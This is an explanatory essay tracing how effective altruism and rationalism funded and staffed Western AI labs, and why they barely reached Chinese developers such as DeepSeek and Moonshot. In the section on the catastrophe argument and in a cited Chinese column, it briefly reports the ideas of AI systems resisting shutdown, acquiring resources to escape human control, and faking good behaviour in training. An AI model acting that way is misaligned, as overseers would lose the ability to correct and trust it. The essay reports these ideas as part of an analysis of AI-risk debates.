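# Why effective altruism and rationalism barely reached Chinese AI labs

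## What are effective altruism and rationalism, and how did they shape Western AI labs?

Effective altruism and rationalism are two overlapping movements that formed in the English-speaking world in the late 2000s. Together they supplied the Western AI labs OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind with money, staff and many of the arguments about catastrophic risk. They have almost no visible presence in the Chinese labs that compete with these companies.

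### The ideas

Effective altruism (EA) is the attempt to work out, using evidence and arithmetic, how a given amount of money or working time can do the most good, and then to act on the answer. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement but does not direct it, describes EA as combining "compassion and care with evidence and reason". Shultz (2026) repeats that definition out of fairness in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, a newsletter post otherwise hostile to EA.

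Accounts of effective altruism usually start with an argument the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. He reasoned that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. According to *Effective Altruism*, an explainer from the news agency AFP published in The Standard, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, which measures what charities achieve. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away at least a tenth of their income.

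The movement's largest funder is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving (2025) in November 2025. It manages the giving of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has helped them give away over $4 billion. Its staff compare causes on importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how badly), neglectedness (how little money it already attracts) and tractability (how much more money would help). Lead poisoning scores highly on all three. It kills around a million people a year, about as many as tuberculosis or malaria, and philanthropists used to spend only $10–15 million a year on it. This method favours serious problems that few donors have noticed, and AI safety looked like one in 2015, when Open Philanthropy began funding it.

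Two further ideas led EA from malaria nets to AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority of our time. Together they imply that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk could be very valuable. Suppose that ten trillion people could still live if civilisation survives. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save ten million lives in expectation, whereas Coefficient Giving credits its global health grants with saving about 100,000. The argument's weakness is that nobody can measure such a small change in the odds of extinction, and the ten trillion is a guess. Global catastrophic risk divides people even within the movement. Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami who supports EA, told AFP that it is the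 most controversial of EA's three big causes, alongside global poverty and factory-farmed animals.

Rationalism here means the community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet forum LessWrong. Its members try to reason well, prefer to express their beliefs as probabilities, and worry about advanced AI. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent system could wipe out humanity. EA took much of its interest in AI from rationalism, and the two share so many people, funders and organisations that "the movement" can refer to both.

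### The argument for catastrophe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and later led a team that examined the beliefs behind its AI spending. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls an early summary of the hypotheses the team studied: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad."

"Soon" means that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, may arrive within decades or less. "Fast" means that AI could then go from human level to far beyond it before governments can react. This could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up progress by doing the research that produces better AI systems. "Big" is the claim that such systems would change economic and military power at least as much as industrialisation did.

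Developers train a model rather than programming its goals line by line, and then infer from its behaviour what it has learned to pursue. Acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off help a system achieve almost any goal, so a capable enough system with a slightly wrong goal might permanently escape human control.

Someone can accept the first three steps but reject the last, expecting a very powerful technology and no extinction. Much of the disagreement about the last step is over how fast capabilities will grow. Slow growth would let engineers find and correct bad goals while the damage is still small, whereas with fast growth the first serious error may be impossible to correct. The argument also does not depend on longtermism. A person who expects AGI within twenty years can fear for people now alive, and many who worry about AI have never thought about the ten trillion.

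### Four routes into the labs

These ideas reached the companies through texts and forums, organisations, funding and career advice. These routes overlapped because the same few hundred people wrote the posts, attended the conferences and sat on the boards.

Effective altruism and rationalism first reached AI labs through writing. LessWrong and the blogs around it gave young engineers a vocabulary for AI risk years before the subject was respectable. Public documents occasionally show this influence. When Open Philanthropy explained its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it listed three sources: two OpenAI announcements and "Should AI Be Open?", an essay from Slate Star Codex, a blog popular among rationalists. In 2019, Ben Mann, later a co-founder of Anthropic, published a post titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist".

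DeepMind's link to the movement began with Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which held an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. In 2009, The New Atlantis reported, Yudkowsky sat on a panel there with the investor Peter Thiel, who told the audience he had found it natural to get on board with the Singularity and "save the world". A year later, two of DeepMind's founders were on the programme with Yudkowsky. Demis Hassabis spoke on combining neuroscience and machine learning as "a new approach to AGI", and Shane Legg spoke on how to measure intelligence in general.

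Thiel later invested in DeepMind. So did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became one of the most important donors to work on AI risk. By his own account, Tallinn took no part in the first round, contrary to the common story that he and Thiel both funded the company from the start. His fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the shares. The documented links are a shared stage and some early money, at a time when few investors would listen to a pitch about AGI. Hassabis and Legg already wanted to build AGI when they arrived.

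The funding of OpenAI is better documented. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a three-year, $30 million grant. Karnofsky, by then its executive director, joined OpenAI's board and took on oversight of its safety and governance work with one other member. His colleagues expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the work the money funded. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) and for serious study of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy hoped to bring OpenAI closer to groups such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which it also funded.

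Open Philanthropy made the grant to get close to OpenAI, reasoning that if transformative AI came within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than organisations that only studied the risks. In line with this reasoning, it gave much less to MIRI, which had worked on the problem for much longer. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records a grant that October of $3.75 million over three years, one-eighth of OpenAI's. The OpenAI write-up also discloses close personal ties between the two organisations. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

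Four years later the Amodei siblings were running their own company. Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, which Tallinn led and Moskovitz joined. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then the best-known donor in EA, led the next round, of $580 million. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh took part, and Tallinn invested again. Anthropic had around 40 employees at that point. Neither announcement lists how much each investor contributed, and people with no particular tie to EA, such as the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, also invested. Still, donors to the movement's causes led both rounds.

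Career advice is the least documented of these influences. The best-known source is 80,000 Hours, a charity that came out of the Oxford EA circle. It tells readers which jobs it believes do the most good, and it has long ranked work on AI risk near the top. Nobody counts the engineers who read an article and then applied to a lab, but the movement's funders did have this effect in mind. In its case for the 2017 grant, Open Philanthropy mentioned "improved career options" for people who wanted to do safety research in industry.

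The movement of staff is easier to see. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help with safety strategy (Fortune, 2025) and later led the rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Carlsmith joined that November to work on the document that sets out the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. In February 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, signed up for an EA conference in San Francisco. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's lab combined. The count comes from Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it is unlikely to be a hostile source. Still, thirty people is a small number for a company that investors then valued at $380 billion.

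### What the movement did not cause

Supporters and critics of EA both have reasons to exaggerate its influence. Coefficient Giving claims to have "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist who attended an EA conference in New York in October 2026, told AFP that without EA's pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously even today. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attributes the push for regulation to a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

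The movement did not create OpenAI. Elon Musk helped set it up in 2015 because he feared AI, and the founders first planned to make AI safe by distributing it widely. Open Philanthropy disagreed with that plan at the time. OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about funding when it already had other substantial sources of income. EA also did not pay for the large models. The $704 million from Anthropic's two early rounds got the company started, but its biggest private investors by the time it went public in November 2026 reportedly included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several venture capital firms.

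Their influence on the technology was more mixed. Neural networks, graphics chips and very large training runs came out of ordinary academic and industrial research. But Christiano was the lead author of a 2017 paper on training systems from human preferences. He and others pursued this method for safety reasons, and it later helped make chatbots usable. Chinese developers could adopt it without sharing, or even knowing about, the worries that had prompted it.

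### The labs step back

The EA label became a liability after FTX collapsed in 2022 and Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the terminology and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". She has since compared Anthropic to people who share some of a political party's ideology without belonging to the party. In January 2026 her brother Dario published an essay warning against "doomerism", which he said included thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. The rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the word was a slur and that Dario was caricaturing people more worried than himself to appear sensible and moderate.

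The pressure grew, and by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking EA by name for promoting AI "doom" (Forlini, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, 2026). Critics called the campaign a distraction from the public's own growing concern. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort to make Dario Amodei the face of that doom. Amodei says he is not part of EA. According to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a White House memo accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families".

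He may well be right, but the denial doesn't tell us much, because EA has no leader and no formal membership to resign from. Anthropic seems to have distanced itself much more from the EA name than from EA ideas. Amodei has signed the Giving What We Can pledge, all seven Anthropic co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and Karnofsky, now Amodei's brother-in-law, works on the company's safety policy. In September 2026, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", Amodei published a long essay arguing that the growing risks justified a slowdown.

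### The Chinese counterparts

Six Chinese developers matter for the comparison. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM series. MiniMax is a Shanghai start-up. Qwen is Alibaba's model team, and Seed is the research arm of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. To have a history like Anthropic's, any of them would need engineers who had grown up reading something like LessWrong, a backer like Tallinn, an institute or conference where the engineers and backer could meet, and somebody telling talented graduates that a job at the lab was the best thing they could do for the world.

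## How far have they reached into China and its AI labs?

Outsiders rarely get to ask the staff of Chinese AI labs how they imagine the future. In late April and early May 2026, a group of writers and researchers, most of them from the United States and Britain, spent nine days asking them in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. SAIL, a media company, organised the trip. Between them, they met people from all six developers compared here and from several other firms, including Xiaomi, Ant Group and 01.ai, the company of the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee. Kevin Xu, a newsletter writer who was on the trip, estimated that they had covered about 85% of the leading labs.

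Afra Wang writes in *Mandate of AI* (2026) of being the only member of the group who had grown up in China. About 30% of the group spoke Mandarin. Some meetings were long question-and-answer sessions in conference rooms, where the visitors felt like foreign dignitaries. Others took place over pizza, at dinner or in hotel lobbies.

### What the visitors heard

Most of the researchers they met were in their mid-twenties. Many were still doctoral students, on internships that last a year or two and give them the same access to data and computing power as permanent staff. When Xu asked how they defined AGI, several people at different labs gave the same answer, "AGI is when the AI can replace me!" They seemed excited by the prospect and said they would happily move on to something else. Xu titled this part of his account "No Philosopher Kings" because he had found no equivalent of the Western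 researchers who debate AI's effects on podcasts and lobby legislators about them.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models at the American institute Ai2, formed a similar impression. He writes in *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (2026) that far fewer Chinese researchers had developed views on the economics or long-term social risks of their models, or wanted to influence them. His more philosophical questions simply confused researchers, even those who spoke excellent English. One answered by citing the writer Dan Wang's idea that engineers run China while lawyers run America. Lambert at first attributed all this to humility. On 7 May he corrected the article, writing that the researchers had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change.

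*Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* (2026), by a British analyst of Chinese media, describes Moonshot as one of the most research-minded companies on the itinerary. The visitors also heard the most direct comments on catastrophic risk there. Moonshot's technicians called AI safety research "overrated" and saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence in their own models, because the company had too little computing power to build it. One of them worried more about jobs than about extinction.

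Most of the major Chinese labs do employ safety researchers, according to *Eight Days in China* by White, the Linux Foundation's chief technology officer for AI. But their work centres on content moderation, regulatory compliance and preventing misuse, and White found little of the existential discussion familiar from Anthropic or OpenAI. A developer who trained agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) told the British analyst that the hardest problem was stopping them from hacking into websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework and drawn on the work of METR, a Western institute that tests what such agents can do. So at least one Chinese lab has used Western safety research to solve an engineering problem, apparently without adopting the argument about human extinction.

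### Speaking in front of foreigners

The companies wanted to impress the visitors and chose whom they met, usually only a few people at each company. *The Beijing News* quoted an anonymous source whom the group had met on the trip. The source called the exchange a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas, and said that the visitors, apart from staff at the top American companies, had less practical experience than their hosts. The British analyst tells readers to keep this in mind when weighing the observations from the trip.

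Wang gives another reason for caution. The founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have said publicly that they are building towards AGI, yet their researchers made only a modest remark to the group about replacing themselves. Wang regards this as "the wisdom of what not to say". Researchers can safely talk about their own replacement in front of Westerners who may write everything down, but one with elaborate fears about AI would have had good reason to keep them private.

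Readers also have little way to check what the travellers wrote. Xu deliberately presented his main observations as composites, without saying which labs they came from. The accounts also give rather different impressions of what Chinese researchers think about automation. White reports that in eight days nobody described their agents as a way to replace colleagues, and that people overwhelmingly saw AI as a multiplier of what a person can do. Xu and Wang kept meeting researchers who looked forward to being replaced. Both reports could be accurate, since people may joke about their own jobs and still think of their product as a helper.

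A reader who claims to work at one of the labs commented on Lambert's article. Lambert had praised the mutual respect among Chinese labs, but the reader objected that the rivalry was real and that people may not have wanted to show it to a visitor. The reader also doubted that strong engineering would be enough to build superintelligence, which in their view needs people "mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence". They wrote that in practice, a pure engineering mindset and power often overwhelm broader thinking about society and morality. If the reader does work at a lab, which is unverified, the comment supports Lambert's main observation because it describes a workplace with little room for such questions, although it also shows that at least one employee has thought about them.

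The trip is therefore good evidence about the working culture of these labs, because several observers with different interests all noticed that existential risk was not an ordinary subject of conversation, and that would be hard to stage across a dozen companies. It is weak evidence about what individuals privately believe, and weaker still about effective altruism. Lambert, Wang and the British analyst never mention EA or rationalism, and none of them describes asking a researcher about either. They noticed that certain worries were missing, but people can belong to the movement without having those worries, or have them without having heard of the movement.

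Ignorance of the Western debate probably doesn't explain what they heard. Every researcher White spoke to reads X daily, where Western researchers argue about AI in public, even though China blocks the site. During the trip, people on the Chinese internet were discussing Anthropic's 245-page report on the capabilities and risks of its Claude Mythos Preview model. According to Wang, they wanted to work out how advanced the model was because they could not use it. Chinese engineers can easily come across the argument that AI could lead to catastrophe, but hardly anyone in their offices seems to treat it as important.

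### Groups, forums and fan fiction

The movement does have some presence in China outside the labs, most of it small and some of it deliberately hard to find.

The best-documented group was at NYU Shanghai, a joint Chinese-American university. In September 2022 a student there started an eight-week course modelled on the introductory fellowships that EA groups run elsewhere. The organisers called it the Arete Fellowship and advertised it without effective altruism's vocabulary. By the founder's count, nine of the 12 participants in its last semester finished. About four took a Giving What We Can pledge or a trial version, roughly three went to an EA conference, and one seriously considered a career in AI safety.

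The fellowship ran for two semesters. The committee that regulates student clubs never approved it, and the group's ties to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford had raised concerns there about foreign influence. Some participants wanted to carry on, but the founder, fearing that others might misinterpret them in a difficult political setting, advised them to reconsider and paused the group indefinitely. The students attended an unusually international university that teaches in English, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how EA would fare at Tsinghua or Zhejiang University, where many of the labs' engineers studied.

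Another student in Shanghai could find no EA group anywhere in China and asked on the EA Forum for help founding a national one. Many forum members downvoted the post, perhaps because Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours had published advice against hasty translation in 2018.

The Tianxia Forum is a meeting place for people already in the movement. Applicants must have spent at least 20 hours or so on existential risk and on global priorities research, the study of which problems matter most. They must also speak reasonable Mandarin or spend at least a fifth of their working time on China. Someone in London or Washington could meet both conditions, so the size of the membership would not show how many members live in China.

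*EA Community Building Initiative in China* is a fundraising page on Manifund, a site for charitable projects. The organisers, who have chosen to remain anonymous, publish articles in Chinese that adapt EA ideas to local readers, then build in-person groups from the people who respond. Most of their money comes from wealthy individuals in China. On Manifund they were asking for $70,000, and the three supporters whose gifts appear beside their comments had given $246 in total. The organisers say that several well-known EA funders have supported them in the past and that they have attended several EA conferences. They aim to build a community of effective donors, and the page does not mention AI.

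Chinese rationalism is harder to trace. In April 2023 Lao Mein, a LessWrong user living and working in China, looked through the country's EA, rationalist and AI safety forums. The resulting post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (2023), was bleak. It reported that most participants were expatriates or lived outside China, and that most posts were in English and repeated or translated Western ideas. Somebody had proposed translating *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the fan fiction through which Yudkowsky brought many readers to LessWrong. Lao Mein begged them never to do it, saying Chinese readers would find the book excruciating. Another user replied that a translation already existed and had pretty good reviews.

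That exchange shows the risk of relying on a single informant, as does the reply from a Chinese reader who had not lived in China since 2015. This reader knew many young Chinese people who wanted to do good, and had recently given an interview on AI safety to the magazine *Sanlian Life Week*. The interview drew more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. An audience of that size shows some curiosity about the subject, but only a few people then got in touch about EA or AI safety.

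Lao Mein's colleagues reacted similarly when Lao Mein described AI risk to them. They rarely denied or played down the problem. Typically they found it really interesting, said they would consider moving to a company that paid well to work on it, and went back to their tasks. Almost no such company existed at the time.

### From a handful of jobs to a research field

A month later, in *AI Safety in China: Part 2* (2023), Lao Mein guessed that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates and most of them effective altruists, and that fewer than ten people were working on technical alignment. These figures were one pseudonymous person's impressions, not survey results. In the earlier post, Lao Mein reported finding only one group doing technical alignment work. Its founder was paying for everything himself because he could not navigate Western non-profit funding,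 and a commenter writing for the group confirmed that it was short of money.

If Lao Mein's estimate was roughly right, the people working on AI safety in China in early 2023 were largely the same people as the country's effective altruists.

This is almost certainly no longer true. Brian Tse runs Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that regularly surveys the field. In late 2025, he said on *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that Concordia had documented about 31 groups in China that had each published a few papers on AI safety. The five leading cities were Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong. An earlier survey found nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced systems, and 11 main groups produced a substantial share of them. According to 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, Shanghai AI Laboratory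 and an alignment group at Peking University now publish research on the risks of AGI, often with approaches close to those of Western safety organisations.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Lao Mein's, because he was guessing at the number of jobs and Concordia counted groups that publish. A university team may write three papers on safety without employing anyone to work on it full-time. Still, if the 31 groups averaged just two people each, they would have more than 60 people in total, at least three times his upper figure. 80,000 Hours gives a figure of about 100 people, but that is for 2021 and covers everyone in the world who was working full-time to improve coordination between China and the West on AI safety. Nobody seems to have published a headcount of full-time safety researchers in China.

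Most of the growth came from universities and state-backed institutes, which had domestic reasons for taking up the subject and whose senior scientists had begun to warn publicly of catastrophe. They borrowed from Western texts, including some by writers close to the movement. But citing a paper on alignment doesn't make a professor part of the movement, so the count of 31 research groups doesn't show how many effective altruists there are in China.

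### Concordia AI

Concordia AI, called Anyuan in Chinese, is the Chinese safety organisation with the clearest personal ties to the movement. In April 2023, Lao Mein described it as the only significant AI safety group in the country, although it was then working only on building up the field.

Brian Tse, Concordia's founder, started out at Tsinghua University and a start-up that made hardware for deep learning. He had also been an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile from a Singaporean AI conference. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the Go-playing program AlphaGo made him curious about how societies should govern AI, and that he went to Britain to study the question. There he became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at the University of Oxford, and presented his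 work at DeepMind in London. Around 2019, two years after Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, he advised OpenAI on how to release GPT-2 and other early language models. He then returned to Beijing, helped the Beijing Academy of AI write ethical principles, and founded Concordia at around the same time.

Tse passed through Oxford, DeepMind and OpenAI when all three had links to the movement, a path close to that of many Western safety researchers of the period. Concordia AI has kept up the connection. Its first survey of Chinese AI safety appeared on the EA Forum as *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), and one of its analysts has answered questions there about where to find people in China who sympathise with alignment research. Effective altruism's main website has also advertised a Concordia job in Beijing, *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity*.

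Concordia's Chinese connections are at least as important to its work. It takes part in national standards committees, advises government bodies, and co-wrote a framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory for managing severe AI risks. GovAI's staff profile of Brian Tse lists him as an adviser to the World AI Conference, a member of the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, and an expert for a national think tank on science and technology. GovAI still counts him as an affiliate.

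Tse describes Concordia as an independent social enterprise, and his published profiles do not name its funders. A job advertisement is not enough evidence that the movement funds it. I also think "an EA organisation" is the wrong label, because Concordia does so much of its work with Chinese officials and companies, even though Tse got part of his training at institutions close to the movement. The Beijing Academy of AI has a looser tie to the movement, through Tse's work on its principles. The documented connections for the university groups and Shanghai AI Laboratory are joint work with Concordia and a shared research literature.

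The host of The Cognitive Revolution said to Tse that people in the Bay Area's AI companies had known one another for years and had all read Yudkowsky, whether or not they agreed with him. He asked whether anything similar connected the Chinese hubs. Tse, who knows both communities, replied that technology and policy circles are closely intertwined in Chinese cities, so views on policy questions may be more coherent from one hub to the next. He did not name any writer, forum or set of ideas as a Chinese counterpart to the culture of LessWrong.

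### Links to the six developers

Career advice, one of the routes that took the movement into Western labs, also covers Chinese ones. 80,000 Hours names DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot and Z.ai among the companies where a safety researcher might try to have an impact. It says the researcher should work under leaders who already care about the risks, because attitudes are hard to change from inside, and should accept that the job might only speed up a dangerous technology. A job at Z.ai could also harm a later career in the United States, which has placed the company under trade restrictions. It is unknown how many readers, if any, have followed this advice.

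There is no publicly known institutional link between the movement and the six Chinese developers. No movement donor is known to have led an investment in them as Tallinn did for Anthropic, nobody like Karnofsky is known to have joined a board, and no founder has announced a conversion to effective altruism. The movement's presence elsewhere in China is small: a few discreet groups, some donors, an online forum, and one influential safety organisation whose founder has personal ties to it. It is still unknown how many engineers at these companies have read LessWrong or privately fear what they are building, and visitors are unlikely to find out in meetings.

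## Did language and the movement's own caution keep the ideas out?

Part of the movement's absence from China was deliberate. In March 2018 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, advised effective altruists to hold off on translating their material into Chinese and promoting it widely in China. Todd had spent a year looking into how the movement might develop there, spoke basic conversational Chinese, and had lived in the country for almost a year.

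### Todd's case for waiting

Todd (2018), in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, worried most about first impressions. Once websites and news articles have described a movement in a certain way, the description is hard to change, which he called "lock in". His example was 80,000 Hours, which had once promoted "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Many people still thought this was the charity's main focus, although its staff had repeatedly said that other careers usually did more good. In China the government might also censor the movement, so a bad start there would be especially hard to undo.

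The English texts were also out of date. *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's introduction to EA, was an obvious book to translate, but Todd thought it concentrated too much on charity and global health. He and his colleagues had come to care more about careers, policy and global catastrophic risks, so a Chinese edition would have introduced readers to the movement's older priorities.

He also believed that a few committed people were worth more than a large audience. Someone deeply involved might donate 20% of their income, compared with 2% for a casual supporter, and might also work ten times as effectively, which together would make them a hundred times as valuable. Both factors are guesses, and the calculation leaves out the effort of finding such a person. An organiser from the Czech EA group objected in the comments that relying on personal contact makes it harder to find the right people.

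Todd wanted the movement to start with friends, members who already spoke the language, and their acquaintances. Once there were about 100 of them, they could write material and try it out on one another, but would publish only after a lot of testing. He preferred new writing to translation, and asked readers to imagine what MacAskill would have written if he had been Chinese.

David Moss, another forum user, replied the next day that most of this was an argument against mass publicity rather than translation. He knew organisers who wanted a few texts in their own language to share with a small group, and he doubted that groups could reach 100 members without any such texts. Todd answered that in practice people who translated texts also spread them widely.

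A Chinese reader living in the West broadly agreed with Todd but thought his alternative was risky. The Chinese government watches foreign movements that recruit. About ten years earlier, missionaries the reader knew had kept their meetings under 20 people because the police monitored them. Quiet person-to-person recruitment could look more suspicious to the police than a book.

### The problem words

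The first Chinese name for effective altruism was a literal translation, 有效利他主义 (*youxiao lita zhuyi*). According to Todd, the word for altruism implied a lot of self-sacrifice, and the whole phrase sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology, which the government might not like. The last two characters, 主义, mean "-ism" and also end the Chinese words for Marxism and socialism.

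One possible translation of "existential risk", 生存危机 (*shengcun weiji*, "survival crisis"), differs by a single character from 生化危机 (*shenghua weiji*), the Chinese title of the zombie game series *Resident Evil*. Todd feared that the phrase would lack credibility. He also doubted that the usual examples would work in China. Chinese authors lean more on history and old quotations, so he suggested quoting the ancient philosopher Mozi in place of Peter Singer. Appeals for charities in Africa would also be a poor fit, since few Chinese people give abroad and foreign non-profits are not allowed to raise money in China.

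These difficulties are real, but they look solvable. In August 2026 the portal Sina Finance published *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Human existential risk and frontier AI research"), a column by Yu Huashen (2026), an investment director in Hong Kong. Yu calls existential risk 生存风险, "survival risk", which is hard to misunderstand. Longtermism becomes 长期主义, another "-ism", which readers of a financial site may know better as a word for patient investing. In a few pages, the column covers AGI by 2030, recursive self-improvement, models that fake good behaviour during training, and an arms race between great powers, and it cites Toby Ord and Joe Carlsmith. Yu asks for alignment to have at least the same priority as capabilities and insists that this is not scaremongering.

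The column is only one example, by an author with a Canadian MBA, and it doesn't show whether readers found it convincing. But it states the argument for catastrophe in plain Chinese. It credits the ideas to two Oxford institutes and never mentions effective altruism.

Even the phrase Todd disliked has been used to warn readers about AI. The Taiwanese bookseller Eslite stocks the English edition of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The shop's Chinese description warns that all of humanity will face a 生存危機, the same phrase in traditional characters.

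Mainland newspapers carry such warnings too. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a report from the state-run *Global Times* about three Anthropic researchers who feared that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. A Chinese news site carried the report on 10 September 2026, two days after the American outlet Axios published the story. At least by then, neither language nor censorship was keeping this argument from Chinese readers.

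### What has come out in Chinese

The movement's translations came slowly, and mostly through people it knew. In the EA Forum post *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, gpcn reports that a growing group of people working on China and global priorities helped get two important books translated. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, on how to build AI that stays under human control, became *AI新生*, roughly "AI's new life". Ord's *The Precipice*, on existential risk, became *危崖*, "perilous cliff". The same post still advises against broad outreach. In October 2020, a LessWrong user asked whether there should be a Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*, so even people who wanted one did not always know about these efforts.

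Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, wrote the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles. According to his GovAI profile, he also advises several AI authors on publishing in China. Around 2022, Concordia held what it described as the first lecture series on AI alignment in China, with speakers including the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. It translated several alignment texts to advertise the series.

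The Mandarin edition of Yudkowsky and Soares's book will test whether a translation makes much difference. In March 2026 MIRI (2026), where both work, announced that Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian editions were out and that it expected a Mandarin one later in the year. By the end of June, according to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), Dutch, Korean, Portuguese and Japanese editions were also out, and the Mandarin and German ones were still to come.

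Apart from the Harry Potter fan fiction, these are texts about AI or human extinction. None of them is an introduction to effective altruism.

### Could one post have held China back?

Some people in the movement think Todd's advice did damage. Sasha Cooper, who gave $40 to the anonymous Chinese organisers on Manifund, wrote that a single post, "speculative, outdated and honestly mildly insulting", seemed to have stymied community building in China. Cooper objected that Todd treated reaching China as a matter of finding the right words, when the movement should be talking with Chinese people and could improve its own ideas by doing so. The organisers are kinder to Todd. They quote his call for a local movement built from scratch and say they arrived at the same plan separately.

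Within a week, a commenter noticed that *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* had become one of the most upvoted posts in the forum's history. At least 30 later posts and comments link to it, the most recent from July 2024. Five of them come from discussions of China, and others deal with subjects as remote as invertebrate welfare. In a movement with few funders, doubts from someone in Todd's position could easily discourage a volunteer who needed a grant.

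Todd revised his view in January 2022. He thought he might have been too negative about smaller, culturally closer countries, and wished he had put more emphasis on the importance of expanding into new languages. He now favoured building a capable team of native speakers and then investing heavily in it, and praised the Tianxia Fellowship in China as an example. But he still thought his warnings had been important for "high stakes countries" such as China and Russia. That August, Open Philanthropy was looking for bilingual people to translate material on AI safety and effective altruism. So the movement's general reluctance to translate lasted about four years, but its caution about China lasted longer.

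I doubt Todd's post explains much about the labs. The movement was already short of people before he wrote it. A couple of years earlier, one commenter had tried to start translations into several languages and found the local groups too small to staff them. Fear of political trouble stopped the student group at NYU Shanghai. Anyone in China who wanted to write about these ideas could also ignore Todd, as whoever translated Yudkowsky's fan fiction presumably did.

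Todd also recommended much the same approach that had worked in the West, where Open Philanthropy got close to OpenAI without a mass audience. Introductions to a few well-placed Chinese engineers would have been consistent with his advice and could have reached a lab sooner than a translated book.

The best reply on Cooper's side is that in the West, LessWrong came years before the grants. Most of the young researchers the visitors met in 2026 were still at school in 2018, and a good Chinese blog might have influenced some of them, though nobody can say how many. Todd's advice probably lost the movement some Chinese readers of that age, but for the ideas to reach the labs, a few of those readers would still have had to found, fund or join one with these ideas in mind.

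### The German comparison

In Germany, effective altruists went ahead with translation and outreach. Native speakers set up a foundation that campaigned on policy there and in Switzerland. German editions of *Doing Good Better* and of Singer's book on effective altruism also came out. By 2022 Germany had the largest EA community outside the English-speaking countries, according to a volunteer who was translating longtermist essays at the time.

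Even so, a commenter who drew on the foundation's experience strongly agreed with Todd. Journalists kept asking its members about donations, even when the members tried hard to talk about other things. Many articles also quoted Singer's defence of infanticide in some cases as though it were part of the programme. The commenter thought early mistakes had made these impressions very hard to correct. Todd was right about lock-in, at least in Germany, but lock-in did not stop the movement from growing there.

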